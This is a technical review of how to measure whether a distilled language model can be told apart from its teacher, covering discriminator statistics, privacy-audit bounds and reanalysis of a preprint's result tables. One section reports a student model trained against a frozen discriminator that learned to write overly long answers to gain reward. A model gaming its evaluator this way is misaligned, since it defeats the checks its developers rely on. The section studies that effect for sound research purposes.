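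Taking the maximum over several discriminators adds to the bias. If ten discriminators independently guess at random on 400 answers each, the best of them shows an advantage of 0.047 on average. Real discriminators tend to err on the same answers, which reduces the effect, but an evaluator who tests dozens of architectures and settings and reports the highest result will still overstate the advantage.

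Both biases have simple remedies. The evaluator can use one batch of answers to choose the best discriminator and decide whether to reverse its verdicts, then measure that discriminator's advantage on a new batch, without taking the absolute value. A discriminator that guesses at random will then have an average measured advantage of zero. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep all the discriminators and require stronger evidence for each. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which audits a privacy method called Private Evolution, does this by fixing its attacks before the test and splitting an overall error rate of 5% among all the bounds it computes. With ten discriminators, each would be allowed an error rate of 0.5%. On 400 answers, a discriminator would then need an accuracy of about 56.4% to count as better than chance, compared with 54.1% if it were the only one.

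### Errors that lower the estimate

A trained discriminator is rarely the best one that its architecture allows. It may have been trained on too few labelled answers, or its training may have stopped at a poor solution. Its architecture may also be unable to detect the cue that matters. For example, a classifier that cuts off long answers will miss any habit that appears only at the end. More test answers measure such a discriminator more precisely, but they don't bring the estimate closer to the supremum. The estimate also omits any adversary that nobody has written down.

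Averaging can hide a successful adversary. Suppose three training runs produce discriminators with accuracies of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.50. Their mean accuracy of 0.567 gives an advantage of 0.067, but the first discriminator has an advantage of 0.20. Hasan's definition requires the maximum, but the published advantages come from mean accuracies over three runs. The maximum is closer to the supremum, although the mean better describes a typical training run.

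Choosing the *student* by its test result also lowers the estimate. Suppose a developer trains 20 students that all have a true advantage of 0.10, tests each on 400 separate answers, and keeps the one with the lowest result. Its measured advantage will average about 0.054, purely by chance. The developer has to test it again on new answers to get an unbiased estimate.

### Classifier two-sample tests

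Statisticians have long used classifiers to judge whether two samples come from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the examples from the first sample 0 and those from the second 1, shuffle them, train a classifier on part of the data, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, the number of correct predictions on $n$ test examples follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, so for large $n$ the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(4n)$. An accuracy too high to be plausible under that normal distribution is evidence that the two sample distributions differ.

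They also derive the probability that the test detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + a$ and the evaluator accepts a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, this probability is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a\sqrt{n} - \tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - a^2}}\right).$$

With $\alpha$ at 5% and independent answers, the formula gives these chances of detecting a difference between teacher and student:

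| True advantage of the discriminator | 400 answers | 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 23% |
| 0.02 | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 99.8% |
| 0.10 | 99% | over 99.9% |

A discriminator with an advantage of 0.01 will usually be indistinguishable from one that guesses, even with 2,000 answers. Detecting that advantage 90% of the time would take about 21,000 answers. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that when they "accept" the hypothesis of equal distributions, they mean only that the test failed to reject it.

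The formula also helps an evaluator divide a limited supply of labelled answers between training and testing. The strength of the evidence depends on $a\sqrt{n}$, so using more answers for training helps only if $a$ rises by a larger factor than $\sqrt{n}$ falls. Suppose an evaluator has 2,000 answers. Training on 1,600 gives an advantage of 0.10 and leaves 400 for testing, so $a\sqrt{n} = 0.10 \times \sqrt{400} = 2.0$. Training on 1,000 gives an advantage of only 0.08 but leaves 1,000 for testing, so $a\sqrt{n} = 0.08 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 2.5$, which is stronger evidence of a difference. If the evaluator instead wants the highest lower bound on the advantage, the same trade-off applies, but the quality of the discriminator matters more.

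Simple classifiers can do well in such tests. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers from five pairs of research fields, using a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and between 138 and 394 test papers per pair. The network detected the difference in every trial. A fast test that compares averages of fixed features detected it in 24% to 97% of trials, and a slower version did so in 88% to 100%. When both samples came from the same field, the network wrongly reported a difference in 0.2% of trials.

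A test based on classification accuracy can use examples efficiently, even though accuracy treats a barely correct verdict and a confident one alike. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) found that, for a standard linear classifier on Gaussian distributions, such a test needs at most a constant factor more examples than the best possible test. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) proved that nearly optimal accuracy-based tests exist for several broader families of distributions. Neither result guarantees that a test using a particular text classifier will be close to optimal.

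A two-sample test is designed to detect any difference, which limits its use for distillation. A student with a sixth of its teacher's weights is almost certainly not an exact copy, so the developer learns little by rejecting the hypothesis that it is. The developer needs to know whether the advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$, and can check this with a confidence interval for the advantage.

### When a finite sample can bound the supremum

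For some adversary classes, a finite sample does give an upper bound. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, needed one for a practical problem: predicting how well a classifier, such as a spam filter, will work for users whose email differs from the email it learned from. They measure the difference between two distributions $D$ and $D'$ by the classifiers in a class $\mathcal{H}$:

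$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D, D') = 2\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big|\Pr_D[h = 1] - \Pr_{D'}[h = 1]\big|.$$

If $D$ and $D'$ are the teacher's and the student's answers and $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of adversaries that read one answer, the two probabilities are the rates $r_T$ and $r_S$. The distance is then four times the advantage of the class.

They chose this measure because the alternative, a supremum over every possible event, cannot be accurately estimated from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. A restricted class is easier if its VC dimension $d$ is finite. This is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Dividing the bound of Ben-David and colleagues by four puts it on Hasan's scale. With $m$ independent answers from each model, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

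$$\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{Adv}(h) \;\le\; \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The left side is the ideal advantage. The first term on the right is the best result that any classifier in the class achieves on the sample, and the second is a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

For a modern text classifier, the margin is too large to be useful. Even with a VC dimension $d$ of only 10, 1,000 answers from each model give a margin of 0.28 at 95% confidence. A large network's VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. With $d$ at 50 million, reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 550 billion answers from each model. The bound is a worst case over all distributions, so the real error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

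The first term requires the best classifier in the class, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding it is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. They instead train a classifier by ordinary methods and use its error to approximate the best classifier's error. If training does not find the best classifier, the right side is too small and the upper bound no longer holds.

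Both difficulties disappear if the class is small enough to search completely. Consider the 50,000 adversaries that each look for one particular word and base their verdict on whether the answer contains it. A computer can test all of them on 1,000 prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all $N$ adversaries at once, every empirical advantage lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(40N)}{2m}} \approx 0.085$$

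of the true one, with 95% confidence. If the best word shows an advantage of 0.02, no word in the list gives a one-answer advantage above about 0.11. The margin grows so slowly with $N$ that a million adversaries would raise it only to 0.094. This calculation goes beyond Hasan's preprint, and so does the word test itself, but an evaluator could easily add it to the trained discriminators. Its weakness is that it misses differences in how the two models combine words.

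### Audits of differential privacy

Privacy researchers estimate a similar supremum, and their methods for reporting it are more developed. Differential privacy limits how much a program's output can reveal about any one person's data. A randomised program $M$ is $(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of outputs $O$,

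$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

The condition again involves a guessing game, in which an adversary sees an output and guesses which dataset produced it. *UniAud* (2025) explains that the definition limits how well even the strongest adversary can guess. The program's designers can often prove such a limit because they choose how much random noise to add.

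Auditors run particular attacks and compute a lower bound on $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$. They count how often the attack says "$D$" when $D$ was the input (the true positive rate) and when it wasn't (the false positive rate). Rearranging the definition gives

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}} \ge \log\frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Observed rates can give a misleading bound when put directly into this formula. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an attack that correctly identifies one case out of $N$ and raises no false alarms. The false positive rate is then zero and the lower bound is infinite, but two more trials could make the two rates equal and reduce the bound to zero. Auditors therefore use a high-confidence lower bound on the true positive rate and a high-confidence upper bound on the false positive rate.

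They usually calculate these values with the Clopper–Pearson method. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) defines the lower limit for $v$ successes in $r$ trials as the largest success probability $p$ at which the chance of $v$ or more successes is at most $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5%, the limit exceeds the true probability in at most 5% of audits.

The method carries over directly to distillation. Suppose a discriminator says "student" to 300 of 500 student answers and 100 of 500 teacher answers, and all 1,000 answers come from different prompts. Its empirical advantage is 0.20. With an error probability of 2.5% for each rate, $r_S$ is at least 0.556 and $r_T$ at most 0.238, so the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that the true advantage is at least

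$$\tfrac12(0.556 - 0.238) \approx 0.16.$$

This number rules out any claim of indistinguishability with an $\varepsilon$ below 0.16. It will usually be too low because, as *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) explains for privacy audits, an auditor who wants 95% confidence has to allow for the chance that luck inflated the number of correct guesses.

The correction can be severe when samples are small, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) shows that it sometimes reduces a positive bound on $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{DP}}$ to zero. Even without a correction, the largest finite bound that $k$ trials can produce grows only with the logarithm of $k$, and is about 6.9 for 1,000 trials. This logarithmic limit comes from the ratio in the definition of differential privacy. An advantage is a difference between two rates and never exceeds 1/2, so a few thousand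 answers can measure a large advantage well.

Privacy auditors can also compare the lower bound from an audit with the upper bound from a proof, a contrast that *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) draws. If the two bounds are close, the true value lies in a narrow range. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) states that a lower bound above the claimed guarantee is evidence that the guarantee is false, and *Debugging Differential Privacy* uses audits in this way to find flawed algorithms. An evaluator of a distilled student has no upper bound, so if the best discriminator found has an advantage of 0.05, the evaluator cannot tell whether the ideal advantage is close to 0.05 or much larger.

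### Students trained against a discriminator

A low tested advantage means even less if the student has learned to beat the test. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train students with the help of a discriminator. It starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives every answer a score, and it learns to score the teacher's answer $T(x)$ above the student's answer $S(x)$ by minimising

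$$-\log \sigma\big(D(T(x)) - D(S(x))\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The student receives the score of its answer as a reward, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In one experiment, the discriminator was frozen after being trained on the student's early answers. After about 300 further training steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, averages 329 on the main test set. The student's reward came from the discriminator, so it had found answers that the discriminator rated highly but that anyone could have recognised by their length. A low advantage for that discriminator would have been no evidence that the supremum was low.

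When Ye and colleagues instead updated the discriminator along with the student, training remained stable for thousands of steps. An automatic judge of answer quality gave their largest student 52.1, about the same as the teacher's 51.7. But the student's answers averaged 439 tokens, a third more than the teacher's. Answers from a student they trained by plain imitation averaged 319 tokens and shared more word sequences with the teacher's, though they scored lower for quality. An adversary that measured only length might well have a smaller advantage against the imitation-trained student, although average lengths alone don't determine that advantage.

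In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with a 7-billion-parameter student. Just before each of 748 updates, they tested the discriminator on new pairs of answers, one from the teacher and one from the current student. On average, it scored the teacher's answer higher in 89.4% of pairs. The student was therefore still easy to identify from a pair, at least for a discriminator trained alongside it.

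However, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41.4%. An evaluator using the discriminator from one of those moments might have concluded that the two models were nearly indistinguishable, or that the student seemed more like the teacher than the teacher itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that these lapses occur because the discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If the student shifts from inventing facts to refusing needlessly, invented facts disappear from the discriminator's training data, and it can lose the ability to recognise them even though the student may produce them again.

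They therefore kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and drew half of each training batch from it. Accuracy then averaged 90.3% and fell below 50% only once, to 46.1%. These figures come from a single run, and the steadier accuracy may be partly due to differences in how the two students developed.

### Fresh and adaptive adversaries

Hasan's students learned by imitation alone, without training against a discriminator, so this problem does not affect their results. It would arise if developers used the empirical advantage as a training target, or used a discriminator's outputs to choose training prompts, which Hasan suggests could make distillation more efficient.

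The remedy is to test with adversaries that played no part in making the student. After the developer finishes the student, the evaluator trains new discriminators on its answers, preferably with different architectures from the one used in training. Only then does the evaluator collect the answers for the final test, so the student can't have learned to fool these discriminators and they can't have memorised the test answers. The evaluator can also test with discriminators saved from earlier stages of the student's training, which takes little extra work, since the student may have lost the habits that once fooled them.

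An adaptive evaluator uses each result to plan the next attack. If a discriminator is most confident on prompts that request a table, the evaluator can collect more answers to such prompts and train a specialist discriminator on them. Hasan names adaptive discriminators, human experts and prompts generated with a discriminator's help as adversaries that might reveal further differences. If the claim is about random prompts, the final test still needs new prompts from the stated distribution. If the evaluator tests on the prompts that worked best, the result is a lower bound on the ideal advantage for the stronger class of adversaries that choose their own prompts.

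Each new adversary that fails makes the claim somewhat more credible, depending on how much it differs from earlier ones. Ten copies of one classifier with different random starts add much less evidence than a classifier, a human expert and a program with its own copy of the teacher. A developer who reports a low advantage should therefore report which adversaries were tried, including those that failed, and how much effort went into each.

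## What trained discriminators detected

Hasan trained two kinds of classifier to tell the teachers' answers from the students'. Both did worse after distillation, but some students were easier to detect with one kind than with the other. Several of the published results look more like failures in training the classifiers than evidence of good imitation.

### The experiment

Hasan generated the 5,000 prompts from templates, with between 300 and 600 in each of ten categories. They include requests for code or summaries, prompts that touch on medical or legal risks, and prompts that are ambiguous, self-contradictory or contain typing errors. The categories appear in the same proportions in the 4,000 training prompts and the 1,000 held-out ones. The prompts cover many kinds of behaviour but don't imitate what users send.

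The teachers are Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the students are the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Hasan tested each student as its developer released it (the base student) and again after training on the teacher's answers (the distilled student). A base student already shares much with its teacher because both come from the same developer, so only the change between the two tests shows what distillation achieved.

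Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA, the method Hasan used to train the students, freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, so that the model computes with

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and $r$ is 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This saves memory but limits how far the student can move towards its teacher, because $BA$ can change a layer's output in at most $r$ independent directions.

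The two discriminators start from DistilBERT and RoBERTa, encoders that already represent English text well. Each of the three training runs used a different random seed, which fixes random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.

Hasan describes six types of adversary but publishes advantages for only two, the discriminators that read a prompt with one answer and the pairwise judge. The preprint gives no score for the prompt-only discriminator that was meant to reveal leaks, or for discriminators that read only the answer or its embedding. It therefore reports no result for one of Hasan's stated questions, whether a discriminator can identify the student from the answer alone.

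### Similarity and advantage before and after distillation

The table gives the mean cosine similarity to the teacher's answers, as well as the discriminators' results, with the spread over three runs. Each advantage is the absolute difference between the mean accuracy and 1/2.

| Student | Cosine | DistilBERT accuracy | DistilBERT AUC | DistilBERT advantage | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa AUC | RoBERTa advantage |
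|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 0.788 | 0.778 ± 0.026 | 0.868 ± 0.025 | 0.278 | 0.584 ± 0.119 | 0.656 ± 0.171 | 0.084 |
| Qwen, distilled | 0.862 | 0.598 ± 0.009 | 0.658 ± 0.022 | 0.098 | 0.553 ± 0.045 | 0.594 ± 0.056 | 0.053 |
| Llama, base | 0.814 | 0.649 ± 0.022 | 0.702 ± 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.657 ± 0.049 | 0.737 ± 0.063 | 0.157 |
| Llama, distilled | 0.874 | 0.545 ± 0.004 | 0.566 ± 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.499 ± 0.001 | 0.527 ± 0.027 | 0.001 |

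A discriminator gives each answer a score and labels it "student" if the score exceeds a threshold. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen student answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen teacher answer. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is 1/2 for a discriminator that guesses at random.

Distillation reduced DistilBERT's advantage by 65% for Qwen and 70% for Llama. DistilBERT still had a substantial advantage against the distilled Qwen student, so Hasan is right that a cosine of 0.862 does not make a student indistinguishable. But the results contain no clear case where a student with a higher cosine was easier to distinguish from its teacher. DistilBERT's advantages rank the four students in the same order as their cosines do. RoBERTa's advantages give a different order only because of its low score on the base Qwen student, which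 is doubtful for reasons given below.

Hasan's cosines lack a baseline comparing the teacher with itself, but *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives one for word overlap in five commercial chatbots. Two answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt had a mean ROUGE-1 score of 0.660, compared with 0.499 for answers from different chatbots. A perfect copy of one of these chatbots would therefore score only about 0.66 against the original.

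Hasan also tried training the Qwen student on the prompts where a student trained on 500 answers was least similar to its teacher. This disagreement method did not consistently beat random sampling that kept the categories in proportion. With 2,000 prompts, the mean cosine was 0.853 for random sampling and about 0.851 for each of two versions of the disagreement method.

### Why the two discriminators disagree

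DistilBERT detects the base Qwen student more easily than the other three, with an advantage of 0.278, but RoBERTa achieves an advantage of only 0.084 on the same student. An evaluator who set $\varepsilon$ at 0.10 and trained only RoBERTa would have passed this student, even though it had learned nothing from its teacher's answers.

One possible explanation, suggested by the large spread of RoBERTa's results, is that one run did much better than the other two. Hasan publishes only the mean and spread of the three runs. If the spread is a standard deviation and no run scored below 1/2, one run must have had an accuracy between 0.72 and 0.75, and the other two between 0.50 and 0.53. For example, accuracies of 0.500, 0.500 and 0.752 give the published mean of 0.584 and standard deviation of 0.119. Under the same assumptions, one run had an AUC between 0.84 and 0.90, about as good as DistilBERT's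 average of 0.868.

On this reading, which is an inference that Hasan does not report, RoBERTa can detect the base Qwen student nearly as well as DistilBERT can, but two of its three training runs failed. Hasan's definition uses the best adversary, so RoBERTa's advantage would be between 0.22 and 0.25 instead of the mean of 0.084. Distillation reduced RoBERTa's mean advantage on Qwen by only about a third, from 0.084 to 0.053. The same method puts the score of RoBERTa's best run against the distilled student between 0.58 and 0.62, so its best advantage would have fallen by at least 45%, and perhaps by two thirds.

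This is a well-known problem when training such encoders on small datasets. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that training runs that differ only in their random seed sometimes produce a degenerate classifier. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) counts a run as failed if it does no better, or barely better, than a dummy classifier that always predicts the most common label, and excludes failed runs from its averages. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), failures became much more frequent when BERT, the model from which DistilBERT derives, had only 1,000 training examples. The cause was the smaller number of training steps that came with the small dataset, rather than the dataset's size itself.

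An evaluator can therefore train for longer, use more seeds, and drop failed runs. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) used 20 seeds, while Hasan used three. Dropping failed runs is legitimate here because the aim is to find the strongest adversary, not to report how well RoBERTa usually learns a task, as long as the evaluator identifies the failures using answers outside the final test.

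### An accuracy of almost exactly one half

RoBERTa's accuracy on the distilled Llama student was 0.499, with a spread of only 0.001. Hasan presents this as a fall to near chance, but three discriminators that were guessing would rarely agree so closely. Even if the test used all 2,000 available answers, a guesser's accuracy would typically vary by about 0.011 from run to run, so three runs would come this close together less than 3% of the time.

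A discriminator that gives every answer the same label, or that uses only the prompt, scores exactly 0.500 each time, which would explain the tiny spread. The AUC of 0.527 shows that the scores were not all identical, but nearly all of them may have fallen on the same side of the threshold.

If the discriminator gave nearly every answer the same label, the 0.001 advantage is another result of failed training, not evidence that the distilled Llama student imitates its teacher well. DistilBERT's accuracy of 0.545 on the same student suggests that there were differences to detect. Publishing the rates $r_S$ and $r_T$ would show whether the discriminator favoured one label this heavily, since both rates would then be close to 0 or both close to 1.

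### The results by category

Hasan also reports discriminator accuracy on the distilled students for each prompt category. The table adds the number of prompts in the suite and a count of test answers that would explain the published values.

| Category | Prompts in suite | Inferred test answers | Qwen accuracy | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-boundary | 600 | 48 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
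| Robustness perturbation | 300 | 24 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Domain technical | 500 | 40 | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| Ambiguous | 400 | 32 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Instruction conflict | 400 | 32 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Coding | 600 | 48 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Reasoning | 600 | 48 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Summarization | 500 | 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Style and format | 600 | 48 | 0.479 | 0.500 |
| General questions | 500 | 40 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

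The inferred numbers are based on the assumption that Hasan tested on a fifth of the 1,000 held-out prompts, with two answers to each, or 400 answers in total. Every published value then corresponds to a whole number of correct verdicts. For example, 0.583 is 28 out of 48, 0.542 is 13 out of 24, and 0.575 is 23 out of 40. A test on all 2,000 answers could produce the same values only if all seven counts that differ from one half were multiples of five, which has a probability of about 1 in 78,000.

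The highest accuracy, 0.583, could easily be due to chance because it comes from only 48 answers. A discriminator that guesses gets at least 28 of 48 right about 16% of the time. Across ten categories of these sizes, guessing would produce at least one accuracy of 0.583 or higher more than 80% of the time. The table is therefore no evidence that safety-boundary prompts make the Qwen student easier to tell from its teacher than other prompts do.

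It also cannot be a breakdown of the main result. A discriminator's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies in the categories, weighted by their sizes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_c.$$

The Qwen counts add up to 202 correct verdicts out of 400, an accuracy of 0.505. DistilBERT's accuracy of 0.598 would require about 239 correct verdicts. The Llama counts also add up to 202. No published Llama discriminator has a run that could have scored 0.505, because DistilBERT's runs are close to 0.545 and RoBERTa's are close to 0.499.

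Hasan suggests that the main discriminators may rely on cues that appear across the whole set of answers rather than within each category. This can't explain the gap if the same discriminator produced both results, because its overall result is the weighted average of its category results, whatever cues it uses. Perhaps Hasan trained a separate discriminator for each category. Each would have had at most 192 answers to learn from if it used the rest of the held-out answers. Or the table may come from a discriminator that the preprint reports nowhere else.

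Whichever discriminator was used, it seems to have learned little. Thirteen of the twenty values in the table are exactly 0.500, whereas random guessing would produce only two or three such values. Most of the values seem to come from discriminators that ignored the answers.

If the main results come from the same 400 answers, RoBERTa's three runs on the distilled Llama student must have classified 200, 200 and 199 of them correctly, since no other combination gives the published mean and spread. The margin of error on each accuracy would be about 0.05, much larger than the 0.004 or 0.009 suggested by the spread between runs. DistilBERT's 0.598 on the distilled Qwen student would still be clearly above chance, but its 0.545 on the distilled Llama student would not.

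Larger tests do find big differences between kinds of task. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had written an answer, with 320 answers for each kind of task. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier was right 95% of the time on tasks that involved arguing a case or giving advice, but only 36% of the time on tasks that involved rewriting a given text. Modarres and colleagues suggest that a rewriting task fixes much of the content and structure, which leaves less room for a model's own habits. A student could therefore have a low advantage on a prompt suite simply because many of the prompts leave little freedom.

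### Traces of the teacher in the student

Hasan's results suggest that training a student on a teacher's answers brings its writing closer to the teacher's. Other researchers have studied the same effect by trying to recognise the teacher from the student's text.

Sun and colleagues trained two base models, one from the Llama family and one from the Gemma family, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. The training answers thus influenced how the models wrote more than the starting networks did.

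In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted one language model separately to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini. They attributed each text to the family whose adapted version predicted it best, relative to how well that version predicted text from unrelated models. For each of six published students with known teachers, they attributed the largest share of its texts to the true teacher's family, with shares ranging from 63.3% to 93.6%.

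Ko and colleagues also tried the method on models with no reported teacher. It attributed 93.8% of the texts from a MiniMax model and 85.2% of those from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 to Claude. These figures do not show that either company distilled Claude, and Ko and colleagues do not assume that they did. The method can choose among only three model families, and models can write alike for other reasons, such as shared training text. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of a classifier's options, it labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, the closest match among the remaining options.

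Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, add a comparison with an earlier version of the student. For an answer $y$ that a candidate teacher gave to prompt $x$, they compute

$$\ell_R(x, y) - \ell_S(x, y),$$

where $\ell_S$ is the student's average loss per token on that answer and $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's. The difference shows how much more predictable the answer has become to the student. The candidate whose answers gained most is the likely teacher. With 19 students they had trained themselves and four candidates, this method identified every teacher correctly. It needs the token probabilities of both versions, which Hasan's adversaries don't have.

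The same experiment shows that a student can have a higher embedding similarity, the measure behind Hasan's cosines, with a model it never learned from than with its own teacher. When the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B, its answers were the most similar to the student's in 95.3% of comparisons. When the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this fell to 3.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

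Recognising a teacher in this way is a different task from telling it apart from its student. A student may resemble GPT enough for a classifier to choose GPT over Claude and Gemini as the source, yet still differ from GPT in ways that another classifier can detect from a single answer.

### Closely related models in other experiments

Sun et al. and Modarres et al. measured how well classifiers distinguish models as closely related as Hasan's. The table compares their results with DistilBERT's on Hasan's Qwen pair.

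| Source | Models compared | Accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan | Qwen2.5 3B and 0.5B, base | 0.778 | 0.278 |
| Hasan | Qwen2.5 3B and 0.5B, distilled | 0.598 | 0.098 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | 0.631 | 0.131 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B and 72B | 0.855 | 0.355 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B with two sampling methods | 0.596 | 0.096 |
| Modarres and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B | 0.746 | 0.246 |
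| Modarres and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B and its student Gemma 2 2B | 0.779 | 0.279 |
| Modarres and colleagues | Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B | 0.996 | 0.496 |

Hasan's distilled Qwen student was much harder to tell from its teacher than the three published students that Modarres and colleagues tested. DistilBERT could tell the Qwen student from its teacher about as often as Sun and colleagues' classifier could tell apart two sets of answers from the same model, one produced by always choosing the most probable token and the other by random sampling. However, Hasan's student had trained on prompts from the same templates as the test, which should have made it harder to detect.

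The classifiers also differ, and Hasan's were probably weaker. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 answers from each model, and accuracy kept rising until about that number. Hasan's had about 800 from each model if they were trained on the held-out answers not used in the test. Sun and colleagues also cut errors from 8.5% to 3.7% on four models of similar size by replacing BERT with LLM2vec, a larger and newer encoder. A stronger discriminator might raise the advantage of 0.098 considerably, but nobody has tried one on Hasan's models.

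After Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting from the answers and shuffled the words, their classifier still identified which of five chatbots had written them 88.9% of the time. A simple linear classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time. Much of the evidence lies in common phrases. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The one-word adversaries suggested earlier as an easy addition to Hasan's tests would test for cues of this kind.

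LoRA itself may introduce cues that a discriminator can detect. Modarres and colleagues used it to train two models on mathematics problems, then multiplied the learned change $BA$ by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding it to the original weights. A classifier could tell the adapted model from the original more easily as the factor increased, even though the test prompts were general requests. A distilled student might therefore show patterns that come from the training and are absent from both its teacher and its base version.

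These classifiers may not work as well on new kinds of text. Ko and colleagues trained several on text from five model families. The best were more than 99% accurate on familiar subjects and model versions, but about 65% when both were new. Hasan's discriminators faced neither change, because testing used the same models and prompt templates as training.

A classifier can also do better if it sees what the other model wrote. Modarres and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding of all the candidates' answers to the same prompt. With two models whose answers have embeddings $u$ and $v$, this leaves

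$$u - \frac{u+v}{2} = \frac{u-v}{2}$$

for one answer and the negative of it for the other. Whatever the prompt contributes equally to both answers cancels out, and only the difference between the models remains. Accuracy on the Gemma pair rose from 72.7% with ordinary embeddings to 88.5%, and on the Llama pair from 70.7% to 80.6%.

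## Asking a judge to pick the teacher from two answers

Hasan's last adversary is a judge that compares two answers. The challenger draws a prompt, collects one answer from the teacher and one from the student, and shows the judge both in random order. The judge must identify the teacher's answer. Its advantage is again the distance between its success rate and 1/2.

In the pairwise game, the judge sees both models' answers and the hidden bit decides only their order, whereas in Hasan's Definition 1 the hidden bit decides which model answers and the adversary never sees the other model's reply. A pairwise judge is therefore not in the class $\mathbb{A}(q,t)$, and its advantage is not a lower bound on the supremum in that definition.

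Hasan calls pairwise judges a stronger class of adversary. This is right in the sense that any one-answer adversary can do equally well in the pairwise game. It labels both answers, names the one it labelled "teacher" if the labels differ, and tosses a coin if they agree. Let $L_S$ be 1 if it labels the student's answer "student" and 0 otherwise, and let $L_T$ be 1 if it labels the teacher's answer "student". Its chance of being right is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(L_S - L_T)$, which averages to

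$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(r_S - r_T),$$

exactly its success rate in the one-answer game.

Seeing both answers can help far more than that. Suppose the student's answer is always a tenth longer than the teacher's to the same prompt, and answers range from 20 to 2,000 words. A judge can tell almost nothing from the length of one answer, but if it sees both, it can always identify the teacher's by picking the shorter one.

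Half of a pairwise advantage carries over to Definition 1 if the adversary has its own copy of the teacher. The adversary generates a fresh teacher answer, shows the judge that answer and the challenger's in random order, and guesses "student" if the judge picks the fresh one as the teacher's. When the student is answering, the judge picks the fresh answer at its usual success rate, $\tfrac12 + a$. When the teacher is answering, both answers come from the teacher, so the judge picks the fresh one half the time. The adversary's advantage is therefore $a/2$.

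### The experiment with a Llama judge

The judge, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, assessed only the Qwen models' answers. Hasan chose a judge from another family because automated judges may be biased towards particular model families. The preprint doesn't mention training the judge on labelled answers, so it presumably used what it had already learned about how larger models write. If so, the test comes close to measuring which answer looks better, and a student could pass it even if its answers still had patterns that a trained classifier would recognise.

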